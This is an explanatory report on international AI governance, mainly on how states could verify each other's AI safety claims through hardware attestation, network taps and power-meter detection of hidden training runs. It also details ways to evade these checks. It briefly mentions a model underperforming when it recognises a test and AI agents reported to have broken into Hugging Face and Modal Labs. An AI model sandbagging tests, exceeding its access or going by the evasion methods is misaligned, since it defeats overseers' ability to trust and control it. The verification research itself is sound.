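The network of AI safety institutes has the most technical skill. Governments agreed on the idea in Seoul in May 2024, before the Venice meeting, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. It had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

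The network's members run tests together. In the first exercise, several institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. These exercises help lay the groundwork for common standards, because a threshold is of little use if two institutes test the same model and disagree about whether it exceeds it. But the network can't make companies hand over models or members change their laws. Membership doesn't guarantee access to another member's models either. In September, the White House made Britain wait for access.

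China was not among the network's founders. According to MIRI, the leaders of its counterpart body, CnAISDA, include the IDAIS convener Andrew Yao and the scientists Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. Despite these close personal ties to the dialogues, Chinese testers have not taken part in the network's joint exercises.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing and a global framework for sharing information about threats. Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results, so developers do not have to repeat every test in every market. Ten months earlier, the Venice signatories had similarly asked states to make their safety frameworks comparable and recognise each other's.

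Concordia AI points out that the plan appeared under the conference's name, not the central government's, and identified no government body to carry it out. Countries also face a practical obstacle, because they have to test for the same dangers before they can accept each other's results. A European regulator worried about hacking, for example, would learn little from a Chinese filing based on how a chatbot answers political questions.

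At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, China's CAICT took a more practical step by launching an initiative to pool evaluation tools and benchmarks across countries (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). For now, the initiative is a call for others to join.

China's larger project is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. China's partners come mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The organisation's three aims are to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. Its governance work could grow to include safety, but many members probably joined mainly for access to the technology.

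The United States has gathered its own group of countries. In June 2026, at a summit mainly about supply chains for chips and minerals, it and 34 others signed a joint statement that favours growth in AI. That month, the G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents, but their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's existing framework under which developers report on their own practices.

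The United Nations reaches every country but has little power over any of them. Yoshua Bengio, another IDAIS convener, and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair its 40-member scientific panel. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. The chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

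The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva on 6–7 July. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If governments set the agenda, they will probably spend more time on access to AI than on tripwires. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

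Britain's proposal is the newest. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). Two of those four subjects are close to the Venice requests, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law (*Business Quarter*, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026), so slow talks may delay a British duty to report incidents.

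| Body or plan | Tests models? | Sets standards? | What it does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Yes, in joint exercises | Not binding ones; it compares methods | Technical cooperation without China |
| 2025 action plan's shared testing platforms | Not yet | Not yet | A proposal with no named implementing body |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | Possibly later | Its founding members have signed an agreement |
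| UN scientific panel | No | No | Summarises evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | Talks |
| Manchester Compact | No | It might set principles | A proposal for 2027 |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | Talks, with an incident channel |

None of these bodies audits a country's AI regulation, which is the job that the last link of the chain depends on.

### Access to markets

The Beijing signatories called for market access to depend on the international audit. In Venice they took a softer position, citing limits on market access as one example of a penalty. No state is known to apply such a condition.

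In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, already sets safety standards and audits how well countries enforce them. The American aviation regulator also judges foreign regulators against those standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States. Thai airlines were under that restriction from 2015 to 2025. Because the restriction applies even to safe airlines, they have a strong reason to press their government for better inspectors.

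AI has neither the agreed standards nor the auditors. It is also harder to keep out of a country, because models can be downloaded across borders. The EU comes closest, since a developer from any country has to follow the AI Act to sell there. But the Commission judges the developer's conduct under European law, regardless of how strict the regulator is in the developer's home country.

Existing restrictions reflect rivalry more than safety. The United States limits the chips China can buy, and on 16 November it tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their models in China, and a Chinese developer can't lift any of these limits by passing a safety audit.

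In principle, the United States could give China a reason to let auditors in by offering better chips in return for a clean audit. The Beijing signatories' penalty would then also work as a reward. Neither government seems likely to try this soon. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Lim and Kok note that China objects to safety measures that might stop it from catching up.

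The penalty would also be weakest against the countries that matter most. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. If the United States failed an audit, the other signatories would have to give up most of the best models to punish it. A small country that depends on exports would give in quickly, but it probably has no frontier developer to regulate.

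## Checking safety claims between states

An international rule on AI would be hard to enforce without a way to find out who had broken it. American officials, for instance, would not take a Chinese developer's word for a test score.

The Venice signatories asked for research to solve this problem. They wanted "privacy-preserving and secure verification methods" that could confirm test results, the safeguards described in a safety case and, later, other states' declarations of large training runs. They expected these methods to combine independent audits, software that keeps audit trails, and mechanisms on AI chips. The verifiable red lines requested in Shanghai would need similar methods.

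Within one country, an auditor can read records and question staff. A rival state would probably regard a foreign auditor with that access as a spy, so researchers have looked for methods that reveal less.

### What has to be checked

A state that relies on another's word about AI needs to know three things:

1. The developer tested a particular model and got the result it reported.
2. The model now in use is the one the developer tested.
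3. No undeclared model exists.

Cryptography can help a lot in checking a model that the developer has declared, but it can't rule out an undeclared one, because nobody can check a file they don't know about. To rule out undeclared models, a verifier has to find out what the AI chips are doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier AI requires it.

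### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to ban the sale of any model that scores above a set level on a pathogen test. An American developer wants to prove to China that its new model passed. The developer won't reveal the weights, and it must not see the test questions because it could train the model on them. The procedure below largely follows *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety tests inside protected hardware.

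The developer first commits to a model. It runs the weights and code through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the string to China. Changing a single weight would change the string completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights, so the string identifies the model without revealing it. But the hash has to cover everything that affects what the system can do. The same weights can do much more with web search and good tools, so a developer that hashed only the weights could run a stronger system than the one it committed to. The developer could also commit to a decoy, a weaker model that it never intends to sell.

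The two sides then load the model and the questions into a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose encrypted memory even the machine's operator can't read. This hides the weights from China and the questions from the developer. But both sides have to trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor proves it is genuine with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer, so the proof is only as good as the manufacturer's security. Most leading AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company, so Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether the US government had obtained the keys. American officials would have the same worry about a chip from Huawei.

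*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Even perfect hardware cannot fix a bad test. If the model recognises the test and underperforms, China can verify that the score is authentic, but the score will still be misleading.

After the test, the processor signs a report containing the model's fingerprint, the test's fingerprint and the score. China checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Anyone who extracted the processor's secret key, perhaps by opening the chip in a laboratory, could sign any score. A developer could also mislead China with genuine signatures by testing twenty slightly different versions and handing over only the best report, so the agreement would have to require a log of every run. China could also supply a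 new random number for each test so that the developer couldn't reuse an old report.

Once the model is on sale, each server signs the fingerprint of the model it has loaded, and China compares that fingerprint with the one in the report. Under *Attestable Audits*, customers can make this comparison too. Developers update their models often, and even a harmless update produces a new fingerprint, so the two countries would need a rule on which changes require a new test. A developer's internal use of a model is harder to check because no customer can notice a mismatch.

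China could check the developer's safeguards in the same way, by asking for the fingerprint of a filter meant to block dangerous requests. The fingerprint would show that the developer had installed the filter, but not that it worked. This check could also have missed the gap that Anthropic overlooked for eleven months.

If everything works, China knows that a particular model got a particular score and that the servers it can check are running that model. The developer could still run a more dangerous model on servers it never declared.

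### Six layers of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six ways to close that gap. They looked at projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and interviewed 18 experts.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
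| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters estimate how much work the chips do, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of it | Needs a separate cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
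| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Hard to prove to anyone else |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, once fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. But they expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research has progressed substantially. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner.

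The layers are probably less independent than this suggests. A government that threatens its engineers weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. An engineer who tells a foreign power about a secret training run may be committing treason, which will deter most people. But a frontier project involves many people, and the government would have to keep all of them quiet for months.

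### Accounting for the chips

Scher and Thiergart would start by finding the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. This method is simple, and Scher and Thiergart think such access can often make up for missing technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

A chip could instead prove its location remotely, by replying to signals from servers at known locations. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is probably no more than 200 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. But the owner could extract the chip's secret key and have another computer near the server answer for it.

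*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks to enforce American export controls, and think they could also help monitor international agreements. China would want something in return, since checks on exported chips would give it no information about data centres in the United States.

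Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it can check how much of their computing time is accounted for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre has 10,000 chips, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The verifier confirms declared work that took 6.9 million, which leaves 300,000 unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a developer could perform about 4.3 × 10²³ operations in those unexplained hours, less than half a percent of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The developer would need about 230 such data centres, each with the same number of unexplained chip-hours, to reach the threshold in a month.

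However, better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations a dangerous model needs. Developers can also spread a training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. It is unclear whether a developer could use those to break an agreement.

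A verifier can confirm declared work by repeating some of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, repeats that part of the training from the saved copy with the same data, and checks that the result matches. The developer won't allow this on the other state's computers, since that would expose the weights, so the two states need a data centre that both trust. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, proposes a scheme whose two main parts are such a data centre and special-purpose verification hardware in each country's data centres.

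Repeated calculations also rarely match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently. So the verifier has to accept small differences, and a clever developer might hide something within them.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction that would not require inspectors to see any code. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a model together, but sending text answers to customers takes very little. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The chips could still be used to serve customers, but not to train large models efficiently.

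### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a network tap on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device fingerprints all data going in or out and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier, while the developer keeps the original data. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer must send the matching data to a protected facility, where a computer checks whether it fits the declared work.

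Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let the developer see everything the verifier receives, so the developer can confirm that no secrets are leaking.

The verifier checks only a sample of records, so the chance of finding a false one follows the same formula as the chance of seeing a rare failure in safety tests. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a developer who falsifies one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The method is therefore likely to catch a developer who cheats routinely, but unlikely to catch one who needs to smuggle out only a single message.

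The tap is also at the edge of the data centre, so it can't directly stop anyone from training a secret model inside. It is meant to stop them from sending the results out through those cables. Someone could still carry out a disk, so the plan relies on inspectors to watch the building.

### Detecting training from its power use

Some of the most concrete results of 2026 came from measuring how much power chips use. A chip's power use changes with its workload, and an outsider can measure it with a probe around the power cable, without relying on the owner's software.

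Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether physical signals such as power use reveal what type of work a chip is doing. They made 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip while it trained or ran 17 language models, or did unrelated work. Their software identified the type of work correctly 97% of the time, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

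They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though each was new to it. The fourth mixed ordinary use with updates to a small part of the model, and the software caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so even someone who cheated successfully would lose a lot of time.

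A verifier can't anticipate every way to hide prohibited work, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used software that learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate is low for one chip, but 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour at the same rate, so a verifier would have to combine their readings in some way.

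Kimpson also found a serious weakness. The verifier must record the permitted work on the operator's own chips, and the operator can train a model during the recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the software missed every part of one hidden run and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the verifier. Testing the software with openly declared training would not have exposed the problem, because it still detected that training.

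A foreign inspector may never get close enough to put probes on individual chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore asked what a single meter at the building's power supply could detect. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Their software looks for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

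In a simulated data centre, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated it, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the software still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small experiments, hiding training this way took 93–267% more computing power to produce an equally good model.

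Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. Their experiments on real chips used ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time running the model to produce attempts and so looks a lot like serving customers. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, so a detector that missed it would not be much use.

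### How ready the methods are

Two projects are trying to combine these methods into working systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that uses network taps and repeated calculations on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo also hosted the chip for the power experiments.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the start-up's plan to install a verification system on two servers, with 16 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to prove where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute's experts will attack it without showing Lucid Computing their plan in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. The company says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody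 knows how to scale it to 100,000 chips.

The table gives the researchers' own estimates.

| Method | Estimated time or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Possible immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Checks on exported chips | About one year | Avellar and Grunewald |
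| Secure processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| Demonstration network tap | A small team of engineers for a few months, and modest parts | Cankaya and colleagues |
| 16-chip testbed | 18 months | Lucid Computing |
| Most other technical methods | Years of research | Scher and Thiergart |

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024, so on their schedule someone could have tested the secure processor by now. They assumed strong political support, which hasn't arrived. Amodo's survey of the field found that work on physical security and on the computers meant to repeat calculations was not on track, and that nobody had begun attacking those computers to find flaws.

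### The nuclear experiment of 1988

Supporters of AI verification often point to nuclear arms control. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025), for example, cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a case of rivals cooperating on verification.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty had not come into force by 1988, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. That year each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its tests, first in Nevada in August and then at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September.

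The scientists measured yield, the energy that a bomb releases. The Americans lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments on the surface measured how fast the cable shortened. A stronger explosion crushes it faster. The Soviet side preferred to calculate the yield from seismic waves, which stations can record thousands of kilometres away. The scientists used both methods on the same explosions to see how well the results agreed. The two countries signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

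A power meter at a data centre does a similar job to the cable, with important differences. Other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion from its seismic waves, but they cannot detect a training run that way, so AI inspectors depend much more on the host's permission. The cable also measured yield, which the treaty limited directly. Power use indicates how much computing is going on, and that is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Dong adds that developers update models quickly and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

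The two governments had also agreed on a limit fourteen years before they measured the explosions together. But AI engineers are building instruments before anyone has set a limit, so they don't know how accurate the instruments have to be.

The joint trial may be the most useful thing to copy. China and the United States could each install a meter at a small data centre without secret models in the other country, then take turns trying to hide a training run. This would be cheap and would show whether the method works against an opponent with a government's resources. Neither country is known to have proposed such a trial.

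### The one-third target and the verification funds

The Beijing signatories set a target for both government funders and developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice, IDAIS proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, with money from states, philanthropists and companies. It said these should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

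No fund of that kind is known to exist. The closest in form may be the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities in several countries. It pays mainly for research on making models behave as intended, and much less for ways to check other states. Four American companies set up an AI Safety Fund of about $10 million in 2023. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave £59 million to a programme on mathematically guaranteed safety and commissioned a report on secure processors for AI chips. All of these are useful, but very small compared with what the industry spends.

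No large developer publishes the share of its research budget that goes to safety, so nobody can say exactly how tiny it is. In 2023, OpenAI promised its team researching how to control superintelligent AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team had never received it. Baker and colleagues cite that report as evidence that leading companies have sometimes fallen short of such promises.

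Published papers are a rough substitute for spending figures. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. The share of spending could be quite different, because paper counts don't measure spending and companies publish less than they used to.

The American and British government testing bodies together receive roughly $90 million a year. Even if all of it counted as safety research, it would be a third of a research budget of only $270 million, and a single leading developer spends far more than that on research.

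The target also needs a definition, because the Beijing signatories did not say what should count toward it. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer but also easier to sell. A company that counted all such work might come much closer to a third without changing what it does.

### Calls for verification

Dong, at Tsinghua University, argues that countries should cooperate before they rebuild trust, not afterwards as politicians want. AI verification, like Cold War arms control, can begin before the two sides trust each other. Dong would like scientists from both countries to develop tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

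The same article sharply criticizes the American approach. In Dong's view, terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that help protect certain companies and justify export controls. A scheme built on American tests and chips would therefore meet resistance in Beijing even if it worked perfectly, which is a good reason to design the methods jointly from the start.

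In the United States, the strongest push came from the industry's staff, who published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents had also hacked Modal Labs. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the signatories included senior executives. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

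The signatories wrote that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. In the text Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace together, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

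Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, rightly calls the request "vague", since the signatories did not say which tools they meant or who should pay for them. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in reading the letter as a call for verification. That reading still makes sense, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead, but it loses much less if it can see that its rivals have slowed down too.

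Verification would not have to be perfect to have this effect. A large training run takes months, so if a meter exposed a secret run within a day or two, the cheating state would gain very little before the other side could respond.

### Objections

One objection to verification is that it would leak secrets, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Spies can use the same physical signals as inspectors, and Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier experiments in which researchers used such signals to recover the design and even the weights of a neural network, or to reconstruct what users had typed. A probe on every chip would therefore be a lot to ask of a rival. A meter for the whole building is much safer, because it mixes the signals of thousands of chips and needs only two readings a second, compared with ten million for the probe in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. It also detects less, so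 states would have to decide how much secrecy to give up for greater certainty.

Other sceptics expect China to cheat. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports critics' view that Beijing has a long record of deception in arms control and would use talks mainly to complain about export controls. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. These are reasons not to rely on China's promises, but they are weaker as arguments against verification, which is meant to remove the need to rely on promises.

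The technical version of the objection is more serious. A government could build a secret data centre, and none of the 2026 power experiments would detect it because nobody would have installed a meter there. Intelligence agencies and records of chip sales might reveal it. Hiding a few hundred chips seems easy and hiding 100,000 very hard, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a cheating government would need.

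Some of the researchers share these worries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could guide evaders and that others could misuse the mechanisms. Baker and colleagues fear that verification could concentrate power. If a chip can report on its owner and shut itself down, whoever controls that function has power over everyone who uses the chip. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

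### Whether any state has agreed to it

No state has publicly agreed to let another verify its frontier models, data centres or training runs. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September announcements about their dialogue and incident channel, neither of which includes any verification measures.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has the same gap. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. It may also be among the hardest promises to verify, partly because weapons, unlike data centres, don't stay in one place. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would probably face severe political obstacles, because inspectors would have to examine equipment that armies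 keep secret.

Britain's tests of American models are the closest existing practice to one state checking another's safety claims, since a government body examines systems built in another country. But it does this with the companies' consent, and it checks their systems rather than the American government's claims. The September delay showed that the American government can interrupt these tests.

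Most countries could do little checking at present. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. They want countries to coordinate verification so that outsiders can check and compare safety commitments over time.

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026). They discuss how the United States and China could turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. They group the methods for checking these claims into human oversight, technical proof and monitoring of infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials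 and industry.

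## Whether the statements influenced what governments and companies did

A government can do what the IDAIS signatories asked without having read their statements. The only clear case found so far in which an adopter credited IDAIS is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's December 2024 paper. Two of its four authors had signed the statement in Venice, so they were partly adopting their own proposals.

The scientists can brief officials or hold official posts. Officials can cite a statement in a policy document or reuse its wording without crediting it. There is some evidence for each of these routes, mostly from people connected with the dialogues.

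### Briefings

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day in Beijing, and that "officials expressed enthusiasm". It names one guest, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes a similar meeting after the Shanghai dialogue. The audience in Venice included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed the statement.

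These accounts come from the organisers, who name no serving Chinese official or ministry. No official is known to have publicly confirmed the meetings, but they very probably happened, since state-backed institutes co-hosted both dialogues in China. However, guests at such an event have good reason to be polite, and expressing enthusiasm does not commit them to act.

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four conveners, made a much stronger claim after Venice. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang called the statements "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in making policy. Zhang has good contacts in Beijing and may know of internal papers, but doesn't name any policy that drew on the statements, so readers can't check the claim.

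Singer and colleagues report that Lee's company, 01.AI, signed the Seoul safety commitments on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. This was eleven months after the Beijing briefing. But MiniMax signed on the same occasion, and nobody from MiniMax is on the first four signatory lists, so the summit is enough to explain both signatures without any influence from the statements.

Concordia AI published a transcript of one briefing, which its chief executive, Brian Tse, gave to ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024. He told them that scientists in Beijing had agreed on five red lines, including deception and autonomous replication. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU adopted a ministerial statement that lists replication "without explicit human approval or permission" among the severe risks. The Beijing signatories had used a similar phrase, "without explicit human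 approval and assistance", ten weeks earlier.

This may be the closest match to IDAIS wording in any text that governments have adopted, though China did not adopt it. Tse's speech probably did not cause the match, because diplomats usually settle such texts before the ministers meet. The drafters could have taken the idea from the Beijing statement or from AI evaluators, who had used the ministers' term "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023.

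Tse also asked for continuous testing for early-warning indicators and for responses that begin when a model crosses a threshold. The Venice signatories proposed much the same four months later. Tse was not among them, so participants in the dialogues may have taken ideas from policy discussions as well as supplying them.

### The founders of China's association

The best evidence of influence concerns CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues profile four people involved in building it: Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the scientist Zeng Yi. Yao signed all five IDAIS statements, Zeng signed the first three, and Xue and Fu signed those from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

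That overlap is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Anyone organizing a dialogue or founding an association with China's best-known AI safety figures would choose roughly these people. They also had these concerns before IDAIS existed. Fu led work on a set of AI principles in 2019, and Xue chaired the body behind the 2021 norms that called for AI to stay under human control.

Singer and colleagues give most of the credit to the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and to the British and American institutes announced there, which made Chinese experts want their own institute. They mention the Oxford statement as one step among several. Their study has some ties to the dialogues. The president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published it, signed the Venice statement, and Oliver Guest, who co-wrote it, had written a paper with Fynn Heide, who runs IDAIS. If anything, those ties would tempt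 the researchers to exaggerate IDAIS's influence, so their emphasis on Bletchley is quite credible.

The wording is stronger evidence of influence. At the Paris launch in February 2025, CnAISDA shared a document that calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, the same term used in the Venice statement. The Chinese version contains a closer parallel, to the Beijing statement. It calls for the international community to have 遏制危险模型分发和运营的手段, or "means to stem the distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Beijing signatories wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". CnAISDA's English translation has "curb the proliferation and operation", which partly obscures the resemblance.

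Two groups are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase separately, so the drafters probably either worked from the Beijing statement or included some of the people who wrote it. The published excerpt mentions "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" but does not name IDAIS. Still, the wording is direct enough evidence to count as attributed adoption. However, CnAISDA adopted the language for a diplomatic proposal and has no power to impose it on developers.

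### Signatories in official posts

Besides the Singaporean officials and the CAICT staff, the signatories include Karine Perset, who was acting head of the OECD's AI division when the Oxford statement came out. A signatory in such a post could bring a proposal directly into policy, but the measures often came before the signatures. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT signed in July 2025, seven months after CAICT's industry alliance published its first safety commitments, and Singer and colleagues treat those commitments as a Chinese version of the ones made in Seoul.

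Singapore is a better case for influence. In April 2025 its government hosted a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that includes work on technical red lines and risk thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Xue were among the lead authors, and SCAI's *Saad Siddiqui* (2025) lists a Safe AI Forum researcher as a contributor. The dialogues and the conference therefore shared people and ideas. But the scientists again spoke for themselves, and a government can accept a list of research priorities much more easily than a duty to test.

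### Documents that name the dialogues

Few official or semi-official documents cite IDAIS by name, and those that do often have signatories among their authors or contributors. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which lists Russell as its first contributor, notes that the dialogues had explored "a similar concept" before the Beijing statement. The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026 cites the Beijing and London statements, and one of its lead authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had signed in Shanghai.

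The ITU, a UN agency, wrote in 2025 that the Oxford and Beijing statements, among others, had "informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", but it did not say which negotiations. Its footnote cites *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues. The citation is less independent than it first appears, because the paper's first author works for the Safe AI Forum, one of the organisers of IDAIS. The paper compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents to find subjects on which the United States and China might agree. That is a sensible way to plan a dialogue, but overlap between two documents does not show where either got its ideas.

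None of the laws, executive orders or government frameworks discussed so far is known to cite an IDAIS statement.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The largest campaign to build on the Beijing statement is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. The call urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

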